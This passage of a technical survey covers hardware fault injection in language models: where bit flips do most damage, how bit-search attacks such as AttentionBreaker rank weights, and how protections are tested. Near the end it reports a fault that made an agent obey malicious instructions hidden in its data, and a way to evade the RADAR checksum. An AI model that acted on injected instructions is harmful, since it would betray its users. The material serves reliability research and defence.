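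| AttentionBreaker | Llama 3 8B | 3 flips in 8-bit weights, 28 in 4-bit |
| Gradient-free index | Llama 2 13B | 12 flips in 4-bit weights |
| Sensitivity entropy | 70 billion weights | 58.4% accuracy after 5,000 flips |
| Zeroing outlier weights | Gemma 2 9B | no effect when choosing by size |

The models named in these five studies are all dense, meaning they use nearly all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many feedforward parts, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The data-free sign-flip method ruined one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that test covered only a few chosen flips and didn't rank its experts or router.

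The choice of data matters more for a mixture-of-experts model. If no token in the batch reaches an expert, the gradients for its weights are zero and it has no activations to measure. SBFA and the gradient-free index would then rank that expert last, even if a fault there would ruin the output on texts that use it. A tester should count how often the router picks each expert and add texts until every expert has received enough tokens.

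Memory is a much larger obstacle for the biggest models. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2,000 GB and their 16-bit gradients another 2,000 GB, enough to fill fifty 80 GB GPUs before counting activations. Every method here also needs a copy of the weights, so if a frontier model's developer keeps them private, only the developer or someone with its permission can run the search.

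## Where injected faults do most damage in language models

A search can find a single bit that ruins a model with 8 billion weights, but most random faults hit other bits. Injecting faults at random shows what a typical fault does and where in the model faults do the most damage. To do this, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built LLMFI, a tool that can inject a fault into a chosen part of a language model at a chosen point in its answer (*Not All Errors Are Equal*).

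### How LLMFI works

A language model generates its answer in stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt and stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each block. The model uses this stored context, called the KV cache, to generate later tokens without processing the prompt again. Prefill normally also produces the first token of the answer, but LLMFI runs a separate pass for it, so testers can distinguish damage to the stored context from damage to the first token. The decode loop then generates the remaining tokens one at a time.

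Each block has an attention part and a feedforward part. In attention, the query-key-value projection computes the numbers that let tokens affect each other, and the output projection turns the result back into ordinary activations. In the feedforward part, the gate-and-up projection expands the activations into a longer list of numbers, and the down-projection shrinks the list back to its original length. The model adds each part's result to the activations that pass from block to block.

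The team tested Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), DeepSeek 7B (6.9 billion) and Gemma 7B (8.5 billion), all in FP16. The 13 tasks were nine sets of multiple-choice questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. For each question and setting, they made 10 runs, each with one random bit flip. A computation fault changed one activation once, while a memory fault changed a weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the output came from the fault. LLMFI slowed each run by only 10% to 15%, and the whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours.

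### The cost of one random fault

The average loss across the three models was never much more than 5 percentage points. The largest losses were on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, computation | BoolQ, memory | HumanEval, computation | HumanEval, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.90 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 4.20 |
| First token | 4.24 | 0.59 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
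| Decode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

These losses are averages in percentage points, and some individual losses are larger. Gemma, for example, lost 5.31 points on HumanEval, about a sixth of its fault-free score of 32.22%.

Computation faults did the most harm while the model was producing the first token. In a multiple-choice test, that token is the answer, so a fault while producing later tokens cannot change it. When the model writes a program or works through a calculation, the first token influences every token after it.

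On BoolQ, however, memory faults did more harm during prefill. A wrong weight affects every prompt token during prefill but only one token in the pass that produces the answer. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that memory faults were more harmful than computation faults on average across more than 13 million injections. Like Reagen's team with image classifiers, they attribute this to a wrong weight corrupting more values than a wrong activation does.

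The table gives the damage per fault but not how often faults occur at each stage. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, prefill does roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the first-token pass. If faults were proportional to arithmetic and each prefill fault still lowered the BoolQ score by 0.90 points, prefill faults would do about 200 times as much total damage as first-token faults. As with layers A and B, the stage where each fault does most harm may not be the stage that causes most failures.

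### Blocks and projections

To compare blocks, Huang and colleagues injected computation faults during the first-token stage and kept the projection and bit position fixed. Accuracy was stable across the early and middle blocks and fell in the last three or four. Phi's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, was 85.20% without faults, 81.26% to 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and 80.16% to 80.39% with faults in any of the last three. Faults therefore lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points in the first 29 blocks and by about 5 in the last three. This difference is much smaller than in some image classifiers, where layers differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

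They attribute the pattern to self-correction, since later blocks can dilute an error from an earlier one, but almost no computation follows the last block to dilute an error there.

Differences between projections were larger. Faults in the down-projection of the last block lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek and 10.4 in Gemma. The gate-and-up projection was the most robust, with the query-key-value projection and normalisation in between. This ranking comes from one block and one task.

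Their explanation is that expanding the list of activations spreads an error over more numbers, while shrinking the list concentrates it. This is incomplete, because LLMFI flips a bit in the result of a projection, after the expansion or shrinking, and the harm a wrong output does doesn't depend on how many inputs went into it.

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. They injected faults into the results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. The down-projection was again among the most sensitive parts, but so was the output projection of attention. The output projection keeps the number of activations the same, as do the much more robust query, key and value projections, so a change in that number can't be why it is more sensitive than they are.

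The two sensitive projections both feed into a normalisation step, which commonly divides every activation in a list by the root mean square of the whole list. If the activations are 1, 1, 1, 1, the root mean square is 1 and normalisation leaves them unchanged. If a fault turns the first value into 1,000, the root mean square becomes 500 and the list becomes 2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002. Normalisation shrinks the huge value to a harmless size but almost erases the other three. Errors in the more robust projections affect only a few values. This explanation fits both studies better, although neither tested it by changing the normalisation.

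### Bits, stored context and decode steps

Flipping the top exponent bit again did the most damage. Flipping it during prefill left Phi with 62.79% accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 80.46% to 92.89% for flips in other positions. Because 92.89% is higher than the healthy model's 84.00%, this test probably used different questions or too few runs to compare the other positions.

Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most robust format, followed by FP16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues found the same order for the three floating-point formats in Qwen2.5-7B. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of that model kept almost all their accuracy.

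Two bit flips in the same weight did more than twice the damage of one. Phi's average score over the 13 tasks fell from 65.5% to 64.0% after one flip and to 61.9% after two. This is probably because a second flip nearly doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit.

The KV cache, which stores the context, withstood faults better than the weights did. Bit flips in the cache lowered accuracy on ARC by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, and keys and values were about equally sensitive. The effect varied much more between individual layers. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in that of layer 9. Both scores are multiples of 1/120, so the gap could represent as few as 11 answers. The test would need to be repeated with more runs before the gap could justify protecting layer 9.

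In longer answers, Phi recovered less often from faults in early decode steps than in later ones. For one mathematics problem, the team also injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Nearly every answer was still right at most steps, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two of them. The team suggests that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation. These steps differ from answer to answer, so they can't be listed in advance as vulnerable layers can.

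### Mixture-of-experts models

Computation faults did similar damage to Phi and to a mixture-of-experts model from the same series, which has 41.9 billion weights. Memory faults did less damage to the larger model. During prefill, a faulty weight lowered its scores by 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, compared with 1.38 and 2.33 for the dense Phi. Many faults hit weights that the larger model wasn't using, because only 20% to 30% of its experts were active in these tests.

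Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where their mixture-of-experts version of Llama 3.2 was slightly less robust than the dense model. It did better on translation and on answering questions about a text. They argue that an error from one expert spreads through the prompt and changes which experts later blocks use. Each team tested only one pair of models, and Sun's team flipped two bits per weight instead of one, so it is unclear whether the mixture-of-experts design itself helps.

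The router is more clearly vulnerable. When Sun's team injected memory faults only into routers during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. But routers hold less than 0.1% of the weights in the Phi model, so a random fault would seldom hit one.

### Mitigations tested with LLMFI

Huang and colleagues used their findings to design four protective measures.

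Running only the down-projections in 8-bit integers raised Phi's accuracy on ARC after a computation fault from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 85.20% to 84.39%. Because fault-free questions lose accuracy, the average improves only if faults affect more than about 39% of questions. On BoolQ, the threshold is about 31%. No usable computer has fault rates that high, so the measure makes sense only where errors caused by faults are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

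**Selective checksums.** A checksum compares the sum of a multiplication's results with a sum predicted from its inputs, and a mismatch reveals an error. The team applied it only to output projections and down-projections, which account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss on four tasks. If all projections were equally sensitive, protecting these two kinds would prevent at most about half the loss. The result supports the ranking of projections outside the last block, but doesn't show how much each of the two kinds contributes. The 31% is a share of operations, not a measured slowdown.

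One way to detect faults is to have the model generate its first token twice and start again if the two differ. This caught 82.2% of the computation faults that lowered accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. It would miss a persistent weight fault that produces the same wrong token both times.

Adding worked examples to the prompt can make a model less sensitive to faults. After a computation fault in the first-token stage, Phi scored 78.46% on ARC with no examples and 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without faults changed little. The team warns, however, that very long prompts can lower accuracy. Because sensitivity depends on the prompt as well as the model, a test should use prompts about as long as those the model will receive in use.

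### Faults in GPU instructions

LLMFI changes numbers inside the model, but a processor also handles memory addresses and other values that no layer contains. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* covers these by flipping bits in GPU registers, the small storage locations that hold an instruction's inputs. The study tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, two each from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. It counted a run as silently corrupted if even one token differed from the fault-free output, and it counted crashes separately.

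A single fault caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Most single-fault failures were crashes, often because a wrong address pointed outside the permitted memory. Flips in the low bits of a register caused crashes in about 17% of runs but silent corruption in less than 1%. Flips in the top exponent bit again caused much more silent corruption, in about 24% of runs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Instructions that often calculate addresses were the most fragile, but they ran rarely. Floating-point additions and matrix multiplications, which ran constantly, were among the most robust.

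The study scored each component by how often the model's final output changed in runs where that component's output changed. The output head had the highest score in every model, above 0.18 in the smallest Qwen3. Attention and feedforward layers scored roughly 0.03 to 0.06, and LayerNorm generally scored below 0.02.

The most fragile layers varied between families. In Llama 3.2, no layer of the 1-billion-weight model had an error rate above 0.1, but the first layer of the 3-billion-weight model reached almost 0.3. In the two Qwen3 models, the error rate peaked at layers 18 and 24. With 5,000 faults per model spread over 28 layers, each layer gets about 180, so an error rate of 5% has a margin of error of at least three percentage points. The high rate in the first layer of the larger Llama model is probably real, but some of the smaller peaks may be noise.

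It is also unclear whether size causes the jump. The larger GPT-2 model's components were about 44% less vulnerable than the smaller model's, but its layers had higher error rates. Across six tasks and three model families, the larger model withstood faults better in only seven of 18 comparisons. Sun and colleagues found no clear effect of size in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

### Why the rankings disagree

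| | Huang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault behind the ranking | one flip in an activation | flips in multiplication results at a set error rate | one flip in a register |
| Stage | first token | prefill | any part of the run |
| Measure of damage | wrong answers | accuracy or perplexity | any changed output |
| Most fragile layers | last three or four | early | varies; first in Llama 3.2 3B |
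| Most fragile part | down-projection | down-projection and output projection | output head |

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. LLMFI injected faults only into blocks, so it never tested the output head, which comes after them. The head's top rank also fits the explanation for why the last blocks are fragile, since no later layer can correct the head's errors.

The results for normalisation are compatible too. The instruction-level study found that most errors arising inside normalisation were harmless. Xie's team studied large errors that enter it from the previous step, and these can wipe out a token's other activations.

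Studies may disagree about whether faults do more damage in early or late layers because they injected them at different stages of inference. During prefill, an error in an early block alters the keys and values that all later blocks store for that token, and attention can spread it to the tokens that follow. An error in the last block has far fewer ways to spread. In the first-token pass, the model processes only one token, so an early error can't damage the context already stored for the prompt, and later blocks can dilute it. None of these studies tested both stages on the same model with the same faults, so this remains a hypothesis. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, which deleted and swapped whole layers instead of injecting faults, found that changes at both ends of a model did the most damage.

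The studies also measure damage differently. The instruction-level study counts harmless changes of wording as damage and LLMFI does not, so a layer where faults often cause such changes could rank high in the first study and low in the second.

### When a ranking carries over

Two studies disagree about how fragile GSM8K is. It was the most fragile task for Sun and colleagues, where memory faults removed 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's score. In the instruction-level study it was one of the most robust, and some models still answered correctly in about 60% of runs after eight faults. Sun's team used 100 problems and included persistent faults in weights. The instruction-level study used transient faults and, because its method is so slow, only one problem that the fault-free model could solve. GPT-2 solves about 1% of GSM8K, so a problem it can solve is very unlikely to be typical.

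Using a single solvable problem does avoid a different error, which arises when the fault-free model scores close to chance. On a task with two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. The three models in the LLMFI study averaged 55.72% on XCOPA, a multilingual test of this kind, so a fault that reduced them to guessing would lower their average by only 5.72 points. On BoolQ, the drop would be 33.71 points. If one fault in ten had that effect, the average loss would be 3.37 points on BoolQ but only 0.57 on XCOPA. Nearly every layer would look robust on XCOPA, and random variation would largely determine their ranking. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and advise testing faults only on tasks that the fault-free model does well.

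Vulnerability to faults also varies between models. The peaks in the instruction-level study fell in different layers for GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and Sun and colleagues found that three models of similar design and size lost between 1% and 2.08% of their performance on average. The down-projection was a more consistent weakness, appearing in five models across two studies. A tester with a new model could reasonably start there, but would still have to measure how vulnerable each layer is.

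### Language-model agents

An agent is a language model that uses software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can therefore notice some of its own errors, but it keeps using the same faulty weights. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times and injected faults in more than 4,300 of those runs. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left them flipped until the run ended. The three models had 27 to 30 billion weights.

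After sending a tool an invalid command, the two Qwen models still finished the task in about a quarter of cases, and Granite 4.1 did in 3.3%. No agent recovered when it repeated one token until it reached its output limit. Invalid commands occurred in 61.4% of Qwen3.8's cases, but its overall task success rose from 51% to 57% when faults were injected. The model may also often send invalid commands without faults, so these recovery rates don't show how well agents correct errors caused by hardware.

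Faults also increased the average length of the output. On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew by 51.3%. Most runs became only slightly longer. Across the three sets of tasks, runs with endlessly repeated tokens produced 96% of the extra output, so a limit on repetition would remove most of it.

The study also found that Qwen3.6 took harmful actions in 33.3% of healthy runs and 42.2% of faulted ones, while the rates for the other two models fell slightly with faults. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 90 faulted runs, too few to rule out chance. Rubey and colleagues call for stronger statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation.

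The study doesn't rank layers, but one of its tests shows a risk of ranking them by accuracy. The team repeated the whole security test with a single fault that had made Qwen3.6 obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Success on the user's own tasks also rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so the faulty weight would have seemed harmless in a ranking by task accuracy.

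## Comparing static and dynamic rankings

A static score can rank every weight in a network in minutes, while fault injection may take days. To find out what the faster method misses, a tester can rank the same places both ways and compare the results. Some measures of agreement give a high score even when the static ranking misses the most damaging bit.

### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of n places. If d is the difference between a place's two ranks,

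ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

Top-k overlap is the share of the top k parameters or layers in one ranking that are also in the top k of the other. Two unrelated rankings of 50 layers will share two of their top ten on average, so an overlap of two in ten is not evidence that the rankings agree.

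Recovery is the share of the truly damaging places that appear in the static top k. To calculate it, the tester has to set a damage threshold and inject faults to find the places that reach that threshold.

In this invented example, a tester has flipped each of ten bits in turn and can afford to protect three of them:

| Bit | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Dynamic rank | Static rank |
|---|---|---|---|
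| A | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| F to J | 1 or less | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

The squared differences add up to 16 + 4 × 1 = 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88. The static and dynamic top threes share two bits. But if damage means losing at least 10 points, A is the only damaging bit. The static top three omits A, so recovery is zero, and protecting those three bits would leave the network exposed to the damaging flip.

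Such a miss is even harder to see in a longer list. If a static score puts the worst of 1,000 bits in 101st place and orders the others perfectly, the correlation is 0.9999 and the two top-100 lists share 99 bits. Correlation also gives the order of harmless bits as much weight as the order of harmful ones, and in most networks nearly all bits are harmless. Correlation is more useful for comparing layers, which are few and usually all matter to some degree, while recovery is the better measure for finding hotspots.

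A dynamic ranking is also an estimate unless the tester injected every possible fault. A static score is therefore unlikely to agree with it more closely than two dynamic rankings made with different seeds agree with each other.

### HarDNN: static scores for feature maps

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, compared both kinds of ranking for feature maps, another name for the channels of a convolutional network. Their study covered 11 trained image classifiers. For the dynamic ranking, they changed one activation at a time and recorded how much the loss changed. They also calculated six static scores, using different images from those in the reference ranking:

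- three scores from forward passes alone: a map's largest activation, its range of activations, and their overall size;
- three scores that also need backward passes: the average size of the gradients, and two estimates of how easily noise in the map would change the answer.

Two rankings of feature maps can be compared by plotting a curve for each. The curve shows the share of total vulnerability, as measured by fault injection, that is covered as maps are added in ranked order. The distance between the rankings is the average gap between their curves.

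The gradient score was the best of the six, with an average distance of 0.067 from the reference. Protecting maps in gradient order would therefore cover about 7 percentage points less of the vulnerability than protecting them in the reference order, averaged over every possible number of protected maps. A random order would have a distance of at least about 0.23, because the most vulnerable 30% of maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability on average.

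Repeating the injections on new images gave a distance of only 0.004 when the team ranked maps by change in loss, and 0.006 when they counted wrong answers. The gradient score's error is therefore not just noise in the reference. But the distance is an average over every number of maps, so it could be small even if the gradient score misplaced the single worst map.

The time saved by using the gradient score varied widely. On GoogLeNet, the score took about five minutes, compared with 8.2 hours for 2,048 injections per map. On ResNet50, it took 2.5 hours, compared with 35.5 hours for the injections. Ranking by loss needs fewer injections than counting wrong answers, because a fault that leaves the answer unchanged still shifts the loss. With 256 injections per map, the ResNet50 ranking was within 0.002 of the one with 2,048. An eighth of the injections should take about 4.4 hours. That is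 about two hours longer than the gradient score, but the ranking is far more accurate, so the static score may not be worth using for a network of this size.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the ranking hardly changed when they replaced an activation with a random value instead of flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer. However, they kept the faulty values within the range the map normally produces. The result doesn't cover faults in weights or flips of the top exponent bit in floating-point numbers.

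### Five bit selectors on three language models

HarDNN could inject faults into every feature map because there are only thousands of them. A language model has too many bits to test each one, so Wang and colleagues took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five selection methods and flipped them one at a time, restoring the model before each flip.

Two of the methods, DNL and 1P-DNL, are static. DNL picks large weights in early layers, and 1P-DNL adds a gradient from one random input. The other three are hybrid searches: progressive bit search, AttentionBreaker, and a gradient-free index from Almalky's team for finding weights that multiply activation outliers. These searches used 16 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia articles.

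The team stored the attacked weights as 8-bit integers. They measured perplexity on 128 other WikiText-2 passages and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions. Before any flips, the models had perplexities between 8 and 14. The table shows how many flips, out of 64, raised perplexity to at least 1,000 and how many cut the model's accuracy by at least half.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Mistral-7B: accuracy |
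|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Gradient-free index | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |
| Progressive search | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 44 |

AttentionBreaker was by far the most successful method on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but only progressive search found damaging bits on Gemma-2-2B. A tester who had run AttentionBreaker alone would have wrongly concluded that no single flip could badly damage Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have weaker activation outliers, though they didn't test this.

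Trial flips did not guarantee success either. By the perplexity measure, the gradient-free index, which uses them, found two damaging bits across the three models, while 1P-DNL found seven without them.

On Llama-2-7B, the two measures of damage give very different results for AttentionBreaker's list. Sixty-one flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, but only one removed half the accuracy. The undamaged model answers 47.1% of these four-option questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, which is more than half of that, so a model reduced to guessing doesn't reach the accuracy-loss threshold. Mistral-7B starts at 64.1%, so it would lose about 61% of its accuracy if reduced to guessing, which is enough to reach the threshold.

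The flips damaged Llama more than its accuracy suggests. After 60 of the 64 flips, its most likely next token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Its accuracy could have stayed as high as it did only if the scoring compared just those four letters.

Perplexity missed some damage on Mistral-7B. Progressive search found 44 flips that removed at least half the accuracy, but at least seven of them left perplexity below 100. Perplexity and accuracy can also both miss a change in the pattern of answers. On Llama-2-7B, 18 of the flips from progressive search made the model give the same answer, usually A, to more than half the questions. At least 14 of the 18 lowered accuracy by less than a tenth.

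### The same bits in vision-language models

Developers often build vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on an existing language model. Wang and colleagues tested nine of these, three for each language model, by flipping the bits they had already found in that language model. All 64 of AttentionBreaker's bits from Llama-2-7B removed at least half the accuracy in all three models built on it. For Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 did so, depending on the model. For the Gemma models, progressive search was still the only method with any bits that did this much damage, and it had five or six.

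These tests used 300 open questions about images. Random guessing scores close to zero on such questions, which helps explain why the bits AttentionBreaker selected in Llama did more damage here than on the multiple-choice MMLU test. The results also add to the evidence that the same locations can remain damaging after further training, because the weights in a vision-language model may differ from those in the original language model.

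### What the five lists don't show

The comparison measures how many bits on each list are damaging. It can't measure what share of a model's damaging bits each list finds, because nobody knows how many each model contains. AttentionBreaker is designed to take all its bits from one layer, so its 61 successes may all come from one hotspot. If so, protecting that layer could stop all of them but leave hotspots elsewhere unprotected.

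Most of the methods were also at a disadvantage because their designers meant them to choose several bits to flip together. Progressive search, for example, chooses later bits to add to the damage from earlier ones, so flipping each bit alone is a poor test of the method. The five methods did not include SBFA, which Guo's team designed to find single flips.

The methods also searched different parts of the models. DNL and 1P-DNL searched only the first five blocks, and the gradient-free index searched one block. None of the methods could choose bits in the token embeddings or the output head. The comparison used only three models and one small set of search texts, so the results are a reason to try several methods but don't establish which is best in general.

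### Predicting change and predicting harm

A static score may predict one kind of damage well and another poorly. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) tested this on prompts instead of weights in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit in the part of Qwen3-8B's KV cache that stores a system prompt, the fixed instructions that many users' requests share.

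Each request received two scores before any faults were injected. The first was the smallest gap between the model's two most likely tokens anywhere in its answer. The second was the share of wrong answers among 16 randomly sampled answers to the request. Each score was judged by how often it ranked a request affected by the faults above an unaffected one.

The token gap was generally better at predicting which answers would change, and the share of wrong samples was generally better at predicting which would become wrong. On a set of trivia questions, only 11% of requests had at least one wrong sample, but they accounted for all 204 harmful results from mantissa flips. On programming problems, only 2.3% of the changes caused by those flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so a score that predicts changes would mostly identify harmless ones. A tester should choose a static score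 for the kind of damage that matters and check how well it predicts that damage.

### Whether software rankings hold on hardware

For a flip in a stored weight, software injection is almost an exact copy of the real fault, because the tester can flip the same bit in the saved model. Ares's predictions came close to the errors on a real chip when bits failed in its weight memory. Faults inside a processor are harder to imitate, and testers do so at several levels:

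- **Application level:** change a weight or activation in the network.
- **Instruction level:** change a value that a processor instruction reads or writes.
- **Register-transfer level (RTL):** simulate the circuit itself, including what each register holds at every clock cycle.

RTL simulation is the most faithful of these and by far the slowest. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) describes a way to get similar results from software. For each type of flip-flop in an accelerator, the method determines which of a layer's outputs use the flip-flop's value, and for how many cycles. In the NVDLA chip design, for example, an input value on its way to the multipliers feeds 16 outputs, so a fault there makes all 16 wrong. The software changes those outputs together instead of flipping a bit in one.

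They checked this with 60,000 RTL injections. Faults in flip-flops that held data had an effect in 8,262 cases, and in all of them the software produced exactly the same wrong values as the circuit simulation. In another 138 cases, the fault hit a control signal that affected one output. The software identified the right output but gave it a random value.

This model treats faults in the controls for a whole layer more crudely. It counts every active one as a failure, although about 9.5% of them turned out to be harmless.

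Flipping single bits in the network's values, without this analysis, underestimated the chip's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. Much of the gap probably comes from the layer-wide controls, which make up 11.3% of the flip-flops and nearly always cause a failure when faulty, but don't correspond to any weight or activation.

The method also offers a way to adjust a software ranking of layers for a particular chip. In simplified form,

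a layer's share of failures ∝ running time × share of flip-flops in use × chance that a fault there causes a failure.

As in the calculations by Tyagi's team, slow layers count for more because faults have longer to hit them.

Tonetto and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction when they simulated faults in a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply numbers and pass them to their neighbours. Across ten image classifiers, software injection gave a vulnerability that was on average 5.3 times as high as RTL injection gave. The researchers counted only wrong answers, and a faulty weight in the array has no effect if the circuit multiplies it by zero. Whether software overestimates or underestimates vulnerability therefore depends on which circuits and failures the test includes.

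Their results also include a real case where one ranking correlates highly with another but misses its worst item. The software and RTL vulnerability rankings of the ten classifiers have a correlation of about 0.83. In software, DeiT-T ranks first, with 9.95% of faults causing a wrong answer, far more than MobileNetV2's 2.67%. In RTL, MobileNetV2 ranks first with 1.00%, and DeiT-T has 0.91%. These rankings compare whole models, so they don't show how the order of layers within one model would change.

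The upper rows of the array are also more critical than the lower ones, because a fault in a control signal can corrupt every unit below it in the same column. A ranking of weights can't show this. The team simulated only the array at RTL and ran the rest of the network in PyTorch, so their tests took on average just 6% longer than software injection. Testers of this type of chip therefore have little reason to use software injection, which is less accurate.

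Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested whether the level of injection changes a ranking. They ranked protective measures instead of parameters. All three measures limit how large activations can become. The team matched the bit error rates at the two levels as closely as they could. These are the accuracies for ResNet18 at the higher rate, in per cent:

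| Version of ResNet18 | Bit flips in weights | Stuck-at faults in GPU arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30.66 | 67.27 |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.26 | 50.35 |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.64 | 71.70 |
| Ranger | 43.92 | 42.53 |

The order reverses completely, so the correlation is −1. Ranger goes from best to worst, and two of the three protective measures leave the network less accurate than no protection. One pair is nearly tied in the weight test, but swapping the two would only raise the correlation to −0.8.

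Esposito and colleagues conclude that moving to the instruction level completely changes the ranking, but their other networks support this less strongly. The same comparison gives a correlation of 0.4 for MobileNetV2 and 1 for LeNet5, where the order doesn't change. The MobileNetV2 figures are also doubtful, because two of its protected versions have different fault-free accuracies in the two halves of the results. The comparison also changed the type of fault along with the level, since one set of experiments used a stuck arithmetic unit and the other used flipped weights.

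*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) tested an unprotected network and its most heavily protected version at both levels. Instruction-level injection confirmed that protection made wrong answers much less likely. This result is more reassuring, but comparing only two versions was an easier test than ranking several similar measures.

A software ranking is well supported for flips in stored weights. None of these experiments ranks the layers of one network both in software and on hardware, so for processor faults the tester should at least adjust the ranking for the chip and retest the layers near the cut-off at a lower level of abstraction.

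### Choosing a method

Static, dynamic and hybrid methods work best together when time allows. A static score can narrow the search to likely candidates, trial flips can confirm which ones are harmful, and random injection can show how much damage to expect from ordinary faults.

Random injection can also find individual hotspots if the tester records every fault. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random flips in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model collapsed in a few trials. The team replayed the faults from those trials one at a time and found single bits that could each cause the collapse.

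How thoroughly a ranking is checked should depend on the harm that could follow if it misses a vulnerable parameter or layer. A gradient score may be enough if a miss would do little harm, but the tester needs trial bit flips from several searches if a miss could endanger people or give an attacker a way in.

| | Static | Dynamic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | None for scores from weights alone; otherwise a few typical inputs | Test inputs like those in real use, preferably with known answers | One or more batches of typical inputs, often without labels |
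| **Compute** | Least: from one pass over the weights to a few thousand forward and backward passes | Most: hundreds or thousands of faults per layer, each with a full set of test inputs | Moderate: gradients or activations, plus a hundred to several thousand trial flips |
| **Type of fault** | A first guess for small changes to weights or activations | Chance faults; for processor faults, use a model of the chip | Chosen flips in stored weights |
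| **Consequence of a miss** | Suitable if a miss is cheap or a later test would catch it | Suitable if average loss matters most; rare disastrous bits can escape | Suitable if one bad flip is unacceptable, but run several searches, because each finds only some of the damaging bits |

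## Using a ranking to protect a model, and testing the result

Protecting every weight equally is simple but takes a lot of memory. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) puts the overhead of an error-correcting code for all of a network's weights at 12% to 20% of the model's memory. A ranking lets an engineer protect only the places where faults do the most damage. The best protection depends on the kind of fault.

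| Measure | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger error correction for chosen memory | repairs flipped bits in the weights stored there | faults in the processor; more flips than the code can repair |
| Duplicated computation | compares two results and repeats the work if they differ | a bad weight that both calculations use |
| Checksums on chosen multiplications | compare the sum of the results with a predicted sum | errors that cancel in the sum |
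| Limits on values | flag or cut values outside the normal range | wrong values inside the range |
| Integrity checks on chosen layers | compare the stored weights with a saved signature | passing faults in the processor; damage done between checks |

Only some hardware can apply stronger error correction to part of the memory. Ribes, Malek and colleagues describe one such design, Odd-ECC, in *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*. It gives each region of data its own level of protection. If a GPU has ECC for its whole memory, turning that on may be simpler than choosing which layers to protect.

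Integrity checks work on ordinary hardware. Javaheripi and Koushanfar hash only the highest-ranked layers and reload the weights if a hash changes. However, the check must be hard to evade. RADAR, another defence, keeps a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. *Rotated Robustness* reports that an attacker who knows the groups can flip a second bit to cancel the change in the checksum, so ruining a model takes two flips instead of one.

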